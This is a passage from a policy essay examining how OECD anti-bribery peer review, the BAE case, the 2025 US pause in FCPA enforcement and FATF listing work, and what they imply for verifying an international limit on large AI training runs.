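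The Working Group cannot fine a government, restrict its trade or bring a prosecution in its place. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page, the organisation suspended Russia's participation in April 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, not over bribery, and kept it subject to monitoring.

### What the participants say

A review might change a government's behaviour in three ways. Other governments can criticise the government in the meetings (peer pressure), journalists and voters can take up a critical report (public pressure), and its officials can learn from colleagues abroad who have handled similar cases.

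A 2015 survey went to 192 government delegates and OECD staff who had recently taken part in the Working Group, and 74 replied. Fifteen delegates and two staff members also gave interviews between 2014 and 2020. About 76 percent of survey respondents said the Working Group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, but only 51 percent said the same of public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt under pressure to act on their own country's recommendations. Just under 70 percent thought the reviews were good at promoting learning, and 84 percent agreed that without the Working Group it would be hard to find out what other countries were doing.

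The interviews help explain why so much pressure produces so few prosecutions. Delegates described tense meetings and said they dreaded a repeat evaluation. Some spent longer negotiating the press release than the report. But the delegates criticised in Paris usually work for a justice ministry or a prosecutor's office. Their colleagues in the finance ministry, who may control the money, feel little of that pressure. One delegate told the government at home about a negative report, and hardly anyone cared. Voters seldom care either, because the victims of foreign bribery live in other countries.

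Most of the interviewees thought that, without a scandal, reviews could help a willing government but seldom move an unwilling one. A large bribery case can change this quickly, because once it becomes public, ministers want to be seen to act, and the Working Group's reports already contain a list of reforms.

The survey's respondents work on the reviews for a living and have some reason to think them useful. More than 60 percent of those contacted didn't reply, and the survey left out ministers, who decide how much money prosecutors get. The survey is good evidence of how the pressure works, but it can't show how many laws or prosecutions resulted.

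### New laws

The reviews have worked best on legislation. Denler reports that every party has passed Phase 1, so they all have a law that largely meets the Convention's standard. Examiners check details such as whether the law covers bribes to employees of state-owned companies, and a government can fix such a gap by changing a sentence in the law.

Britain made the biggest change. After it dropped its investigation of the arms company BAE, the Working Group threatened to issue a warning about British companies, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The BAE scandal had also embarrassed the government at home, so the threat was probably not the only cause. But the threat came from Britain's main trading partners, and the warning would have affected companies that had done nothing wrong, giving them a reason to want a new law.

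Denler gives the reviews much of the credit for this record and contrasts the Convention with the broader United Nations Convention against Corruption, which Denler mistakenly says has no peer review. The UN convention's reviews cover laws and institutions but don't assess whether a country prosecutes companies that break those laws.

### Actual prosecutions

Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, name the ten countries besides the United States that had completed a foreign bribery case by the end of 2008: Canada, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other 23 original signatories had completed none, though most had had laws on the books for years. (Brewster's total of 34 seems to include the United States.)

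The number has since grown. The table adds the United States to Acorn and Allen's count and compares it with later figures from Denler and from the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). The three counts define a completed case slightly differently, so small changes between counts mean little.

| Date | Countries counted | With at least one completed case | Share |
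|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | 34 | 11 | 32 percent |
| About 2018 | 44 | 23 | 52 percent |
| End of 2024 | 46 | 30 | 65 percent |

By the end of 2024, the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 civil or administrative penalties. Sixteen parties had never punished anyone. The number of individuals punished fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most of the recent growth has come from cases against companies, which the OECD links to the wider use of settlements.

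A country can also count as an enforcer because of a single case. Denler notes that the United States and Germany brought almost three-quarters of the criminal cases in the Convention's first two decades. In 2020 Transparency International rated 47 large exporting countries, 43 of them parties to the Convention. It found that only the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Israel enforced actively, down from seven countries in 2018.

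Many cases stall between investigation and trial. At the end of 2021, according to the OECD (2022), 35 parties had 481 open investigations, but only 12 parties had criminal proceedings under way, against 166 people and 14 companies. A government under review can point to an open investigation as a sign of activity, and the details are confidential. By the end of 2024, the number of investigations was about the same, but more cases had reached the courts.

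### How much of this the reviews caused

Nobody can measure the effect of the reviews directly, because every party goes through them, which leaves no comparison group. Other explanations for enforcement are easier to test. In 2011 the political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman argued that American prosecutions had led other governments to act. They estimated that when the United States prosecuted a foreign company or citizen, the odds that the defendant's home country would start enforcing its own law rose more than twentyfold.

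Acorn and Allen repeated the analysis with ten more years of data and found an effect 80 to 85 percent smaller. When they looked at every case a country brought instead of only its first, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The amount a country exported to places with high corruption was a better predictor. Companies that sell to corrupt governments are more likely to pay bribes, so prosecutors at home have more cases to find.

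This weakens the idea that American pressure reliably leads other countries to enforce their anti-bribery laws. It doesn't rule out that pressure worked in particular cases, such as France, which changed its law after the Alstom case. It also means that a low number of prosecutions is not always a failure. Iceland had completed no cases by 2021, but a country with few exporters in risky markets may have few bribes to prosecute. That would not explain a lack of cases in a country that exports heavily to those markets.

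Money is part of the problem too. In 2020 Transparency International judged that police, prosecution services or courts in 25 countries had too few staff, too little training or too small a budget. But governments set those budgets, so a shortage of prosecutors can be a sign that foreign bribery is not a priority.

Reviews seem to have led governments to pass better laws and given reformers inside those governments something to quote. They probably had a real effect on prosecutions in some countries, but a small one overall.

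### What an AI review would examine

No treaty provides for peer review of a ban on dangerous AI training, so the design in this table is an illustration. It assumes all members have agreed to forbid training runs above a certain size.

| Subject | What examiners would ask | What would count against the country |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Does the ban cover subsidiaries abroad and runs split between countries? | A developer could avoid the limit by dividing a run in two |
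| The regulator | How many of its staff can read training logs? Can they enter a data centre without notice? | It has two inspectors, or needs the developer's permission |
| Cases | How many tips did it receive, and what happened to each? | Many tips, no investigations and no explanation |
| Inspections | Do its findings hold up when examiners repeat some of them? | Its figures for computing power don't match the developer's chip purchases |

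Acorn and Allen's finding suggests that examiners should compare a country's number of cases with how much forbidden work it could plausibly be hosting. The number of advanced chips there is a reasonable measure of that. A country with no cases has probably missed nothing if it has 500 such chips, but it should have to show that it looked for such work if it has 200,000.

The last row goes beyond the work of bribery examiners, who talk to companies but don't audit them, because a hidden bribe could be anywhere in a company's accounts. But a training run happens in a known building and leaves logs, so AI examiners could check some of the regulator's work directly.

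Suppose a regulator has approved 20 training runs as legal and the examiners recheck five at random. If the regulator got one of the 20 wrong, the examiners have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If it got four wrong, they have about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one. Rechecking a small sample will probably miss a single forbidden run, but it is a fairly good way to expose a careless or dishonest regulator, as long as the country can't choose which runs the examiners see.

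Finding examiners would be harder for an AI treaty than it is for bribery. Every member of the Convention has prosecutors who understand a bribery case, and each member examines two other countries in every cycle. Few governments employ people who could tell from a developer's logs whether it had understated the size of a training run. An AI treaty would probably need permanent technical staff to do much of this work.

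### The frameworks that already exist for AI

Two existing arrangements resemble parts of this design, but neither would be enough. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer questions about matters such as how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part.

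The framework is roughly equivalent to the second step of a bribery review, without the other steps. Developers volunteer and describe themselves, no examiners visit, and nobody issues recommendations that a developer has to answer two years later. Governments don't fill it in, so the public can't learn from it whether a government enforces its rules. Developers' answers could still save time in a real review. If a developer had published a claim about its security, examiners could ask the national regulator whether it had ever checked that claim.

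The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, though a signature alone doesn't bind a country to carry out a treaty. The treaty is closer to the Anti-Bribery Convention because it places duties on governments. Each party must set up a body to oversee compliance at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that.

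The treaty would do little about dangerous training, however. It mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, and it doesn't require parties to apply it to work that protects their national security. Parties also have some freedom in how they deal with private companies. Governments write their own reports, and examiners from other countries make no compulsory visits. The conference could add a stricter review procedure later, but the duties under review don't include a limit on training.

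### Keeping secrets from the examiners

Bribery examiners need confidential facts, such as the names of suspects and why a prosecutor dropped a case. To protect these, the OECD guide lets a country give sensitive information only orally or leave out names. The examiners may not share the information outside their team and must delete it once the Working Group adopts the report. The published version leaves out confidential details.

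The same rules would not be enough for AI. A bribery examiner can do little with a suspect's name, but an examiner who learns how a developer trained its best model could take that knowledge home to a competitor, even after deleting the files. The United States would not let a Chinese official read OpenAI's training code, and China would be equally unwilling to let an American official into its laboratories.

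The guide also says that a country should not have to disclose anything its own laws protect. In an AI treaty this would be a serious loophole, because a government could classify an entire training project as a military secret and withhold all of it from the examiners.

Examiners could do much of their work without seeing a model. To judge the regulator, they would need its budget, its staff list, its legal powers and a record of what it did with each tip. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, they would need the number of chips, the hours of use and the electricity bills, but not the code or training data. Permanent staff could look at the more sensitive material and tell the national examiners only whether the regulator's conclusion was right. These staff would need security clearance that rival governments accepted, and negotiating that might take years.

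Military projects would remain the hardest case. A government could move forbidden work into its defence ministry if the treaty exempted these projects, but some governments would refuse to sign if it covered them. As one compromise, the treaty could let a country hide what a military data centre is for but require it to declare how many chips are inside. Examiners would then at least know how much computing power they could not check.

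### Reviewing fast enough

The bribery reviews are slow. The OECD guide says all members should complete Phase 4 within five to seven years, but the schedule runs from 2016 to 2026. In June 2026 the Working Group was still adopting follow-up reports from that phase, including the OECD (2026) report on Luxembourg.

Slow reviews are tolerable for bribery, since the methods of bribing a minister change little in ten years, but AI changes much faster. A review and its two-year follow-up take about two and three-quarter years. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model from the start of that period with about a twentieth of the computing power by the end. A recommendation to watch large data centres more closely could be out of date before the government had responded to it.

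Shortening the timetable would help only a little, because a country needs time to answer questions and pass laws. It would make more sense to separate the parts of the review that can wait from those that can't. A regulator's independence, budget and legal powers change slowly, so a full review every three years might be enough. Chip counts and large training runs need reports every month or so, and inspectors who can arrive within days of a tip.

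The Working Group already has a faster channel of this kind. Its members report new cases and laws to one another at regular meetings, even when they are not under review, and can ask why a government has done nothing about a particular allegation. An AI body could hold such a session every month by secure video link. The treaty would have to set the terms for urgent inspections in advance, including who can order a visit and how soon the inspectors must get in. Otherwise, a government hiding a training run would spend weeks negotiating the date, giving the developer time to finish the run and copy the model elsewhere.

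## When governments shield companies or stop enforcing

Peer review can show that a government dropped a bribery case for a bad reason, but it can't revive the case. In 2006 Britain ended a large investigation to protect its relations with Saudi Arabia, and American authorities then pursued the company involved. In 2025 the United States cut back its enforcement, and no other country could take its place. An AI treaty would be vulnerable to both problems, because the governments with the most power over frontier developers also have the most to gain from protecting them.

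### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the Anti-Bribery Convention forbids three things from influencing an investigation or prosecution: "considerations of national economic interest", the effect on relations with another state, and the identity of the people or companies involved. A prosecutor may therefore drop a case because a key witness has died, but not because the company employs 30,000 people or the bribed minister buys a lot of weapons.

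The article doesn't mention national security, so a government can argue that security is a permitted reason. It also leaves investigations subject to each country's own rules, which often give prosecutors wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

### Britain and the BAE case

Margaret Thatcher's government negotiated the Al-Yamamah contract, under which the British arms company BAE sold Saudi Arabia Tornado aircraft and other weapons. Brewster recounts that Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) later investigated allegations that BAE had made $2 billion in corrupt payments to Saudi officials. The SFO dropped the investigation in December 2006. Tony Blair's government said continuing would endanger national security, because Saudi Arabia might stop sharing intelligence about terrorism.

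Many people in Britain and abroad doubted this explanation, since BAE's exports supported thousands of British jobs and Saudi Arabia was negotiating to buy another 72 fighter aircraft. But even if the fear was sincere, the danger came from a foreign government that wanted the investigation to end, so giving in meant dropping a case because of its effect on relations with another state. The best defence of the decision is that governments can't have meant Article 5 to put their citizens' lives at risk. But then any country with useful intelligence could threaten to withhold it to protect a company that had bribed its officials.

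Campaigners challenged the decision in *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008). The High Court ruled that the director had acted unlawfully by submitting to a threat. A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling and held that he could consider the risk to British lives. The Lords did not decide whether he had breached Article 5, because the director said he would have made the same decision even if it was a breach.

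The Working Group was openly sceptical of Britain's reasons, and the United States opened its own investigation. According to Brewster, the SFO responded by starting a new investigation into BAE's business in Tanzania. BAE pleaded guilty in both cases. In the United States, it admitted making false statements about its anti-bribery programme and breaking arms export law, and it paid $400 million. In London, it admitted an accounting offence and paid about $50 million. Together, the fines were less than a quarter of the alleged Saudi payments, and no court convicted BAE of bribery.

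American prosecutors also stepped in when a home government punished a company lightly. After Norway fined its oil company Statoil $3 million over bribes to Iranian officials, the United States used Statoil's American listing to make it pay another $10.5 million. Brewster calls this role a backstop, since a company could no longer count on its own government to protect it. But the charges against BAE depended on what it had told the American government, and a company with no such dealings might have escaped.

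Britain passed the Bribery Act in 2010, partly because of this scandal. Before then, prosecutors in many bribery cases had needed the consent of the attorney general, who is a member of the government. The Act gave that decision to the heads of the prosecuting agencies. This change might not have saved the Saudi investigation, because the director of the SFO had formally made the decision to end it himself, after hearing the warnings about security.

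### The American pause in 2025

The United States could act as a backstop for Britain, but no other country could do so for the United States. Few people expected the United States to need one. Donald Trump had called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012, yet enforcement rose during his first term. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), a law firm's annual review, counts 164 enforcement actions in those four years, compared with 126 in the previous four and 96 under Joe Biden. Many of the 164 came from investigations that began under Barack Obama.

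On 10 February 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause FCPA enforcement for 180 days while the attorney general reviewed existing cases and wrote new guidelines. The White House argued that the law kept American companies from "practices common among international competitors".

The guidelines came early, on 9 June. They tell prosecutors to consider whether the bribery involved a drug cartel or another international crime group, caused an identifiable American company to lose business, or threatened American national security, and whether there is strong evidence of serious, deliberate wrongdoing. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's Criminal Division, said the common thread was "the vindication of U.S. interests". He said other bribery was for foreign prosecutors to deal with.

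The review ended roughly half of the active investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later*, an article by a former State Department anti-corruption coordinator. The Justice Department has not published a figure. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* traces the estimate to two accounts that agree on the share but differ on the timing. One comes from an unnamed source in an article co-written by a former Biden official, and the other from senior officials who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The blog found only one closure that a company had publicly confirmed. Toyota disclosed that the department had ended an investigation into whether its Thai subsidiary paid a judge $18 million to overturn a $320 million judgment.

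It was hard to predict how the Justice Department would treat cases already in court. Two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, were awaiting trial over an alleged $2 million bribe for building permits in India. The department reviewed the case under Trump's order and told the judge it would go to trial. Days before the trial, a new acting US attorney asked for time to review it again. His successor then asked the judge to dismiss the case, citing only a "recent assessment" of how the order applied. The judge dismissed it on 3 April. Yet the department continued to prosecute Carl Zaglin, an American who had bribed officials so he could sell uniforms to the Honduran police. A jury convicted Zaglin in September, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison.

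Trump's order did not apply to the SEC, but the SEC stopped enforcing the FCPA anyway. One of its senior enforcement officials said in March that it would "follow the lead of the DOJ". In July it dropped its own case against the Cognizant executives "as a policy matter", and it filed no FCPA cases in 2025. Its specialist bribery unit disappeared from its directories. At the Justice Department, the number of FCPA prosecutors fell from more than 30 to between 10 and 15, depending on the report.

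Brewster argues that the June guidelines breach Article 5. The Justice Department could answer that nobody can pursue every case, that the guidelines rule out decisions based on nationality, and that prioritising cartels has nothing to do with trade. That is a reasonable defence of most of the priorities, but not of the one on lost American business. Under that priority, a case moves up the list if a French company bribes its way past an American competitor but not if the American company does the same to the French one, so national economic interest influences who gets prosecuted.

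The United States has also participated less in peer review. Just Security reports that the Justice Department did not attend the Working Group's March 2025 meeting. In September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave GRECO, the Council of Europe's separate anti-corruption monitoring body, on 1 January 2027, according to *Can the EU replace the U.S. in GRECO?* (Giufrè, 2026).

### Prosecutions since the pause

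Enforcement continued on a smaller scale. Gibson Dunn lists eight new FCPA and related actions in 2025. The largest settlement was with TIGO Guatemala, a telecoms company that agreed to pay $118.2 million over bribes to legislators. The case fitted the new priorities because drug money had funded some of the bribes. Prosecutors also indicted Smartmatic, a British voting-machine company, over alleged bribes in the Philippines. It was the first company they had indicted in an FCPA case since 2010. Smartmatic, which had sued for defamation over claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, calls the prosecution political. Prosecutors had already charged three of its executives before Trump returned to office.

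More convictions followed in 2026. In August, a jury convicted the banker Asante Berko over bribes for a power plant in Ghana. In October, as Morrison Foerster reports, Charles Finkel pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme that paid a Brazilian tax official more than $14 million, and the former BizJet manager Jald Jensen also pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had charged all three men before the pause, Jensen by 2013, Berko in 2020 and Finkel in 2022. The convictions show that the department still finishes some old cases, but are poor evidence of how many new ones it is starting.

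On 16 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law against foreign officials who demand or take bribes. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) punishes only those who pay bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the charges against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. She allegedly took bribes from a Tennessee company in return for appointments at the consulate, which the company sold to its clients for about $300 each, a price that included its own services.

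The case is much smaller than a typical FCPA case, and it didn't test the law's reach abroad because the consul was in Georgia. Prosecutors have not publicly charged the company that paid. WilmerHale suggests that the company may have cooperated, that charges may come later, or that the payments may fall under the FCPA's exception for speeding up routine work. Still, if American prosecutors mainly pursued officials who take bribes, companies that pay bribes would have less to fear.

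### Whether Europe filled the gap

On 20 March 2025, Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force of anti-corruption prosecutors. The head of the SFO said it was "in no way a reaction" to the American pause. The three agencies' leaders meet once a year, and their staff meet every two months to coordinate cases. By the end of 2025 the task force had no public results, and its leaders had warned that results would take time.

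The task force started from a low base. The table shows how many foreign bribery cases each country concluded with penalties from 2018 to 2021, using data that Brewster cites.

| Country | Cases |
|---|---|
| United States | 145 |
| Germany | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 13 |
| France | 11 |
| Switzerland | 11 |

The three members of the task force concluded 35 cases, about a quarter of the American total. Kozlov (2026), in *Towards Truly Global Anticorruption Enforcement*, finds a similar ratio over a much longer period: 71 actions by the three countries and 320 by the United States between 1977 and 2023. Germany is not a member, although it brought more cases than the three combined.

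Money is one obstacle. Kozlov cites an estimate that a single FCPA investigation costs $1.5 million a month. Britain recently gave the SFO an extra £9.3 million to tackle corruption, which at $1.30 to the pound would pay for one such investigation for about eight months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company under investigation often pays for much of the work, as Siemens did. But Kozlov doubts that companies would do as much for European agencies, which have less power over them.

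European prosecutors were still active in 2025. France reached three settlements over bribes abroad, totaling about €39 million. Britain charged an insurance broker with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador, and a Dutch shipbuilder went on trial. All of these companies were European. Switzerland fined the Swiss arms of two American banks, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, but for weak controls against money laundering, and only 3 million and 1 million Swiss francs. An American company that paid bribes abroad therefore had much less to fear than before, unless its business gave a European prosecutor jurisdiction and that prosecutor was willing to bring a case.

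Kozlov doesn't think Europe should try to copy the United States. He wants the task force to share evidence and fines with the countries where companies paid the bribes, so that those countries could bring more cases themselves. Malaysia, Indonesia and Ghana got none of the money from the 2020 Airbus settlement. Sharing would spread enforcement among more countries, but only where local courts and police are reasonably honest.

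The EU's anti-corruption directive won't soon fill the gap left by the American retreat, because member states have until 2028 to put most of it into national law. Simões, of the Basel Institute on Governance, notes that the retreat had raised expectations of the EU by the time it adopted the directive. National authorities still handle prosecution, as they did under an older EU anti-corruption convention. Definitions and punishments varied widely between countries under that convention, according to Good Authority, a political science website. The directive's common minimum rules should reduce the variation, but they don't guarantee that a government will hire enough investigators.

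Europe has anti-corruption laws and some of the political will to enforce them, but not yet enough prosecutors. In September 2026, Kozlov saw signs in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* that Europe was committed to upholding anti-corruption norms even without the United States. The same month, Transparency International warned in *Anti-corruption gaps are leaving democracy in Europe exposed* that too many European countries were failing to enforce their anti-corruption laws and that several were rapidly getting worse. In October, the European Parliament called for stronger cross-border enforcement (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for landmark anti-graft strategy targeting crime, crypto and lobbying ties*, 2026).

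### National security and AI developers

A government that wanted to protect an AI developer could make a stronger security argument than Britain did for BAE, because it could use a forbidden AI model itself for intelligence, cyber defence or weapons. Britain gained from BAE's alleged bribes only indirectly, through exports and good relations. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose governments both treat AI as a strategic asset.

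Suppose the United States and China have joined a treaty that limits training runs, and an American developer exceeds the limit. The Pentagon wants the model, so it tells prosecutors that a trial would expose military secrets and that stopping the run would let China get ahead. Both claims might be true, and few prosecutors could check them. A Chinese prosecutor would hear the same argument about the United States. Governments can also use security powers against a developer, as the export order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed, but in each case the government decides for itself what security requires.

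A treaty without any security exception would probably not attract either country, but one with a narrower exception might. The exception could let a government keep evidence secret without letting the training continue. A judge with security clearance would have to review the claim, the government would have to notify the other members, and the exception would expire after, say, 90 days unless the judge renewed it. In the BAE case, a rule like this would have made ministers justify their claim about the Saudi threat to a judge who had seen the intelligence and didn't answer to them.

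Another country could also penalize a company when the company's own government will not. BAE paid most of its fines for making false statements to the American government. The EU AI Act, which is in force, lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for supplying false information. A developer that concealed a training run when the Commission asked about it could be fined even if Washington approved of the run.

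The Commission may be reluctant to use that power. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) describes it as caught between enforcing the EU's digital rules and courting the governments whose companies those rules cover. The paper also shows that national regulators enforce data protection law unevenly. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Ireland's regulator, which leads on most of the large American platforms, dismisses almost all complaints without a substantive decision. Putting the Commission in charge of general-purpose AI avoids dependence on one host country, but the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States.

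### The case against AI safety treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, would regard all this as a reason not to sign. They argue that American leadership in AI is part of the country's national security, and that binding limits would sacrifice that leadership. They say countries can't agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which developers and governments would refuse. Nuclear treaties were easier to monitor, they say, because the goal was clear and the components were scarce or bulky. They add that governments "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when a treaty threatens their security or prosperity, so the United States would be bound while its rivals caught up.

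The objection about definitions works well against broad treaties such as the Council of Europe's, which McBride and Thierer discuss. It is much weaker against a treaty that sets a numerical limit on training compute, because inspectors could mostly check it without reading anyone's code. McBride and Thierer anticipate this response and argue that advanced training is rapidly becoming cheaper. That is their best point, because a limit becomes harder to monitor as fewer chips are needed to produce a dangerous model.

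The history of bribery enforcement supports their concern about cheating, and more broadly than they suggest. They worry mainly about authoritarian states, but the governments that dropped the BAE investigation and suspended enforcement of the FCPA were elected. Arms control has a more mixed record. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention against such weapons, which had no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty that did provide for inspections. Those inspections kept the treaty working for many years, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

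A treaty could also take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, so that it wouldn't bind the United States alone. It could let either country suspend its obligations if the other broke the limit. The remaining danger is a violation that goes unnoticed for months. How serious that would be depends on how much a secret training run could achieve before inspectors found it.

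### Safeguards against losing an enforcer

One answer to the American retreat is to have several enforcers. As an invented example, suppose the United States has a 20 percent chance of catching a given bribe, and Britain and France have 5 percent each. If the three act independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 28 percent. Without the United States, it falls to about 10 percent. Five countries with a 6 percent chance each would together have a 27 percent chance, and still 22 percent if one stopped enforcing. The example shows why the size of the second-largest enforcer matters.

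The calculation assumes that one enforcer's retreat doesn't affect the others, but it easily can. In 2025 the SEC stopped enforcing too, even though it had its own legal powers and hadn't been ordered to stop. Foreign agencies with more staff would have made a bigger difference, at least for American companies that did business in their countries. American states could also act. Compliance Chief 360's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement post-FCPA Pause* reports that California's attorney general intends to prosecute foreign bribery under state law and that Manhattan's district attorney was considering how to step in. But a state prosecutor who needs bank records from Ghana normally has to formally request them through the Justice Department.

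The Netherlands, Taiwan and the EU could each already put pressure on an AI developer without American help. The Netherlands controls exports of the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and the EU controls access to its market. But using export controls against an American developer would also hurt many companies that had obeyed the rules, and the United States could retaliate.

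Private lawsuits don't depend on a prosecutor. American courts don't let private parties sue under the FCPA, but shareholders can sue directors who ignored bribery, and a competitor may be able to sue under state law. If Congress had given competitors a right to sue under the FCPA, a company that lost a contract to a bribe in 2025 could have gone to court during the pause. It would have had trouble proving its case, since it couldn't raid an office or use mutual legal assistance. An AI law could let competitors or residents ask a court to halt a forbidden training run. But the American government can sometimes end a private lawsuit by claiming that the case would reveal state secrets, so it might still be able to shield a developer on security grounds.

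Time limits also give some protection against a government that stops enforcing, because prosecutors have five years to bring an FCPA bribery charge and six for an accounting offence. The next president takes office in January 2029, which would leave about 14 months to charge a bribe paid in March 2025. But the basic time limit for a bribe paid in 2022 would already have run out, so Global Anticorruption Blog is too optimistic when it says that Trump's successor would have time to bring any case his Justice Department passed on. The prospect of a later prosecution might still worry an executive who was planning a forbidden AI training run, but prosecution would do nothing about a model that had already been in use for four years.

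Lawmakers can also write duties into the statute, but the kind of duty matters. A president can't repeal a law, so the FCPA remained in force throughout 2025. Trump could still reduce enforcement, because the statute doesn't require any number of prosecutions and American courts rarely order the government to bring one. A general duty to enforce would probably have changed little, but a duty to publish the number of closed investigations, with reasons, would at least have shown whether the Justice Department dropped half of its FCPA investigations. German prosecutors generally must act when they have enough evidence that someone has committed a crime. That may help explain Germany's 40 cases, although Germany also exports far more than France, Britain or Switzerland.

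The most useful duty for AI would take effect without a prosecutor's decision. For example, a developer's licence to buy advanced chips could expire every six months unless independent inspectors confirmed that it had stayed within the training limit. Similarly, the law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges triggered a trading ban after a set number of years without audit inspections. Officials could end bribery cases in 2025 by doing nothing, but under an expiring licence, inaction would cut off the developer's chips. A government that wanted to protect the developer would have to change the law or openly break it.

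## States that stay outside the agreement

When a government that signed the Anti-Bribery Convention shields a company, other members can at least hold it to its commitments. China, India, Singapore, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates never signed. An AI agreement would probably have similar gaps, and they would be more dangerous because a developer needs only one country that allows its work.

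### Large exporters outside the Anti-Bribery Convention

China's absence didn't matter much at first. When governments signed the Convention in 1997, China accounted for about 3 percent of the world's goods exports. It now accounts for around 14 percent, more than any other country. A treaty can therefore cover most of the relevant companies when it starts and far fewer a generation later. In AI, coverage could decline in this way within a few years.

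China made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, but there is little sign that its prosecutors use the law against Chinese companies. India has no such offence, although it has ratified the UN Convention against Corruption, which requires one. In 2020 Transparency International put China, Hong Kong and India in its lowest category for enforcement.

Foreign prosecutors have reached companies and people from these places only through a connection with another country:

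- Keppel, the Singaporean shipbuilder, had an American subsidiary, which pleaded guilty.
- Patrick Ho, a former Hong Kong minister, bribed officials in Chad and Uganda to win business for CEFC, a Chinese energy company. He ran a charity with an office in Virginia, met officials at the United Nations in New York and sent money through an American bank. A New York jury convicted him in 2018, but prosecutors never charged CEFC.
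- In 2024 American prosecutors charged former executives of Azure Power, an Indian solar company that had been listed in New York, over alleged bribes to Indian officials.

The World Bank can also punish companies from countries outside the Convention. It doesn't need jurisdiction over them, because it can refuse to fund contracts for any company that cheats on its projects. In 2009 it barred four Chinese companies for five to eight years over rigged bids for road contracts in the Philippines. But a Chinese builder that has no American listing, avoids dollars and doesn't want World Bank contracts has little to fear unless China prosecutes it.

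The Convention has no penalty for staying out. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and this one doesn't require its members to restrict trade with other countries or lending to them. A country that stays out avoids having to pass laws, sit through reviews and prosecute its own exporters, and its companies can still sell to every member. A country that wants to join must first persuade the Working Group on Bribery to admit it.

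### How the Financial Action Task Force presses outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but together with its regional partner bodies it checks more than 200 countries and territories. Many of them had no say in its rules. The process has five steps:

1. Assessors from other countries examine whether a country's laws meet the FATF's 40 recommendations, and whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes.
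2. A country with poor results gets about a year to improve.
3. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts the country on a public "grey list".
4. The FATF reviews progress three times a year. It takes the country off the list once the plan is complete and inspectors have visited.
5. A country with very serious failings can go on the "black list". The FATF then asks all governments to make their banks take extra care with it or, in the worst cases, to restrict business with it. North Korea and Iran have been on this list for years.

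The FATF can't fine anyone, and most of the punishment for being listed comes from banks that don't want trouble with their own regulators. Banks ask customers in a listed country for more documents, delay their payments or close their accounts. Nobody has to decide to prosecute, so this pressure would survive a change of government better than American bribery enforcement did in 2025.

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold compared capital inflows with and without a grey-listing, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine learning method to help choose which other differences between countries to adjust for. They estimated that a listing reduced inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. They separately estimated falls of 3.0 percent of GDP for direct investment, 2.9 percent for shares and bonds, and 3.6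 percent for bank loans and other flows.

That is a very large effect, and it may be partly a coincidence. Countries often get listed when their institutions are weak, which can put investors off anyway, and the method can adjust only for problems that show up in the data. In a 2017 study of cross-border banking, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect from FATF blacklisting.

Grey-listing may also hurt rich countries less than those in the IMF sample. The United Arab Emirates, a plausible host for AI developers, was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. Foreign direct investment there rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023. The government still made the reforms needed to get off the list, so embarrassment and inconvenience may be enough to change a country's laws even when investors stay.

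According to the FATF's own figures, cited in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result. The FATF may have the same weakness as the bribery reviews, which improved laws much more than enforcement.

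### Other regimes that press outsiders

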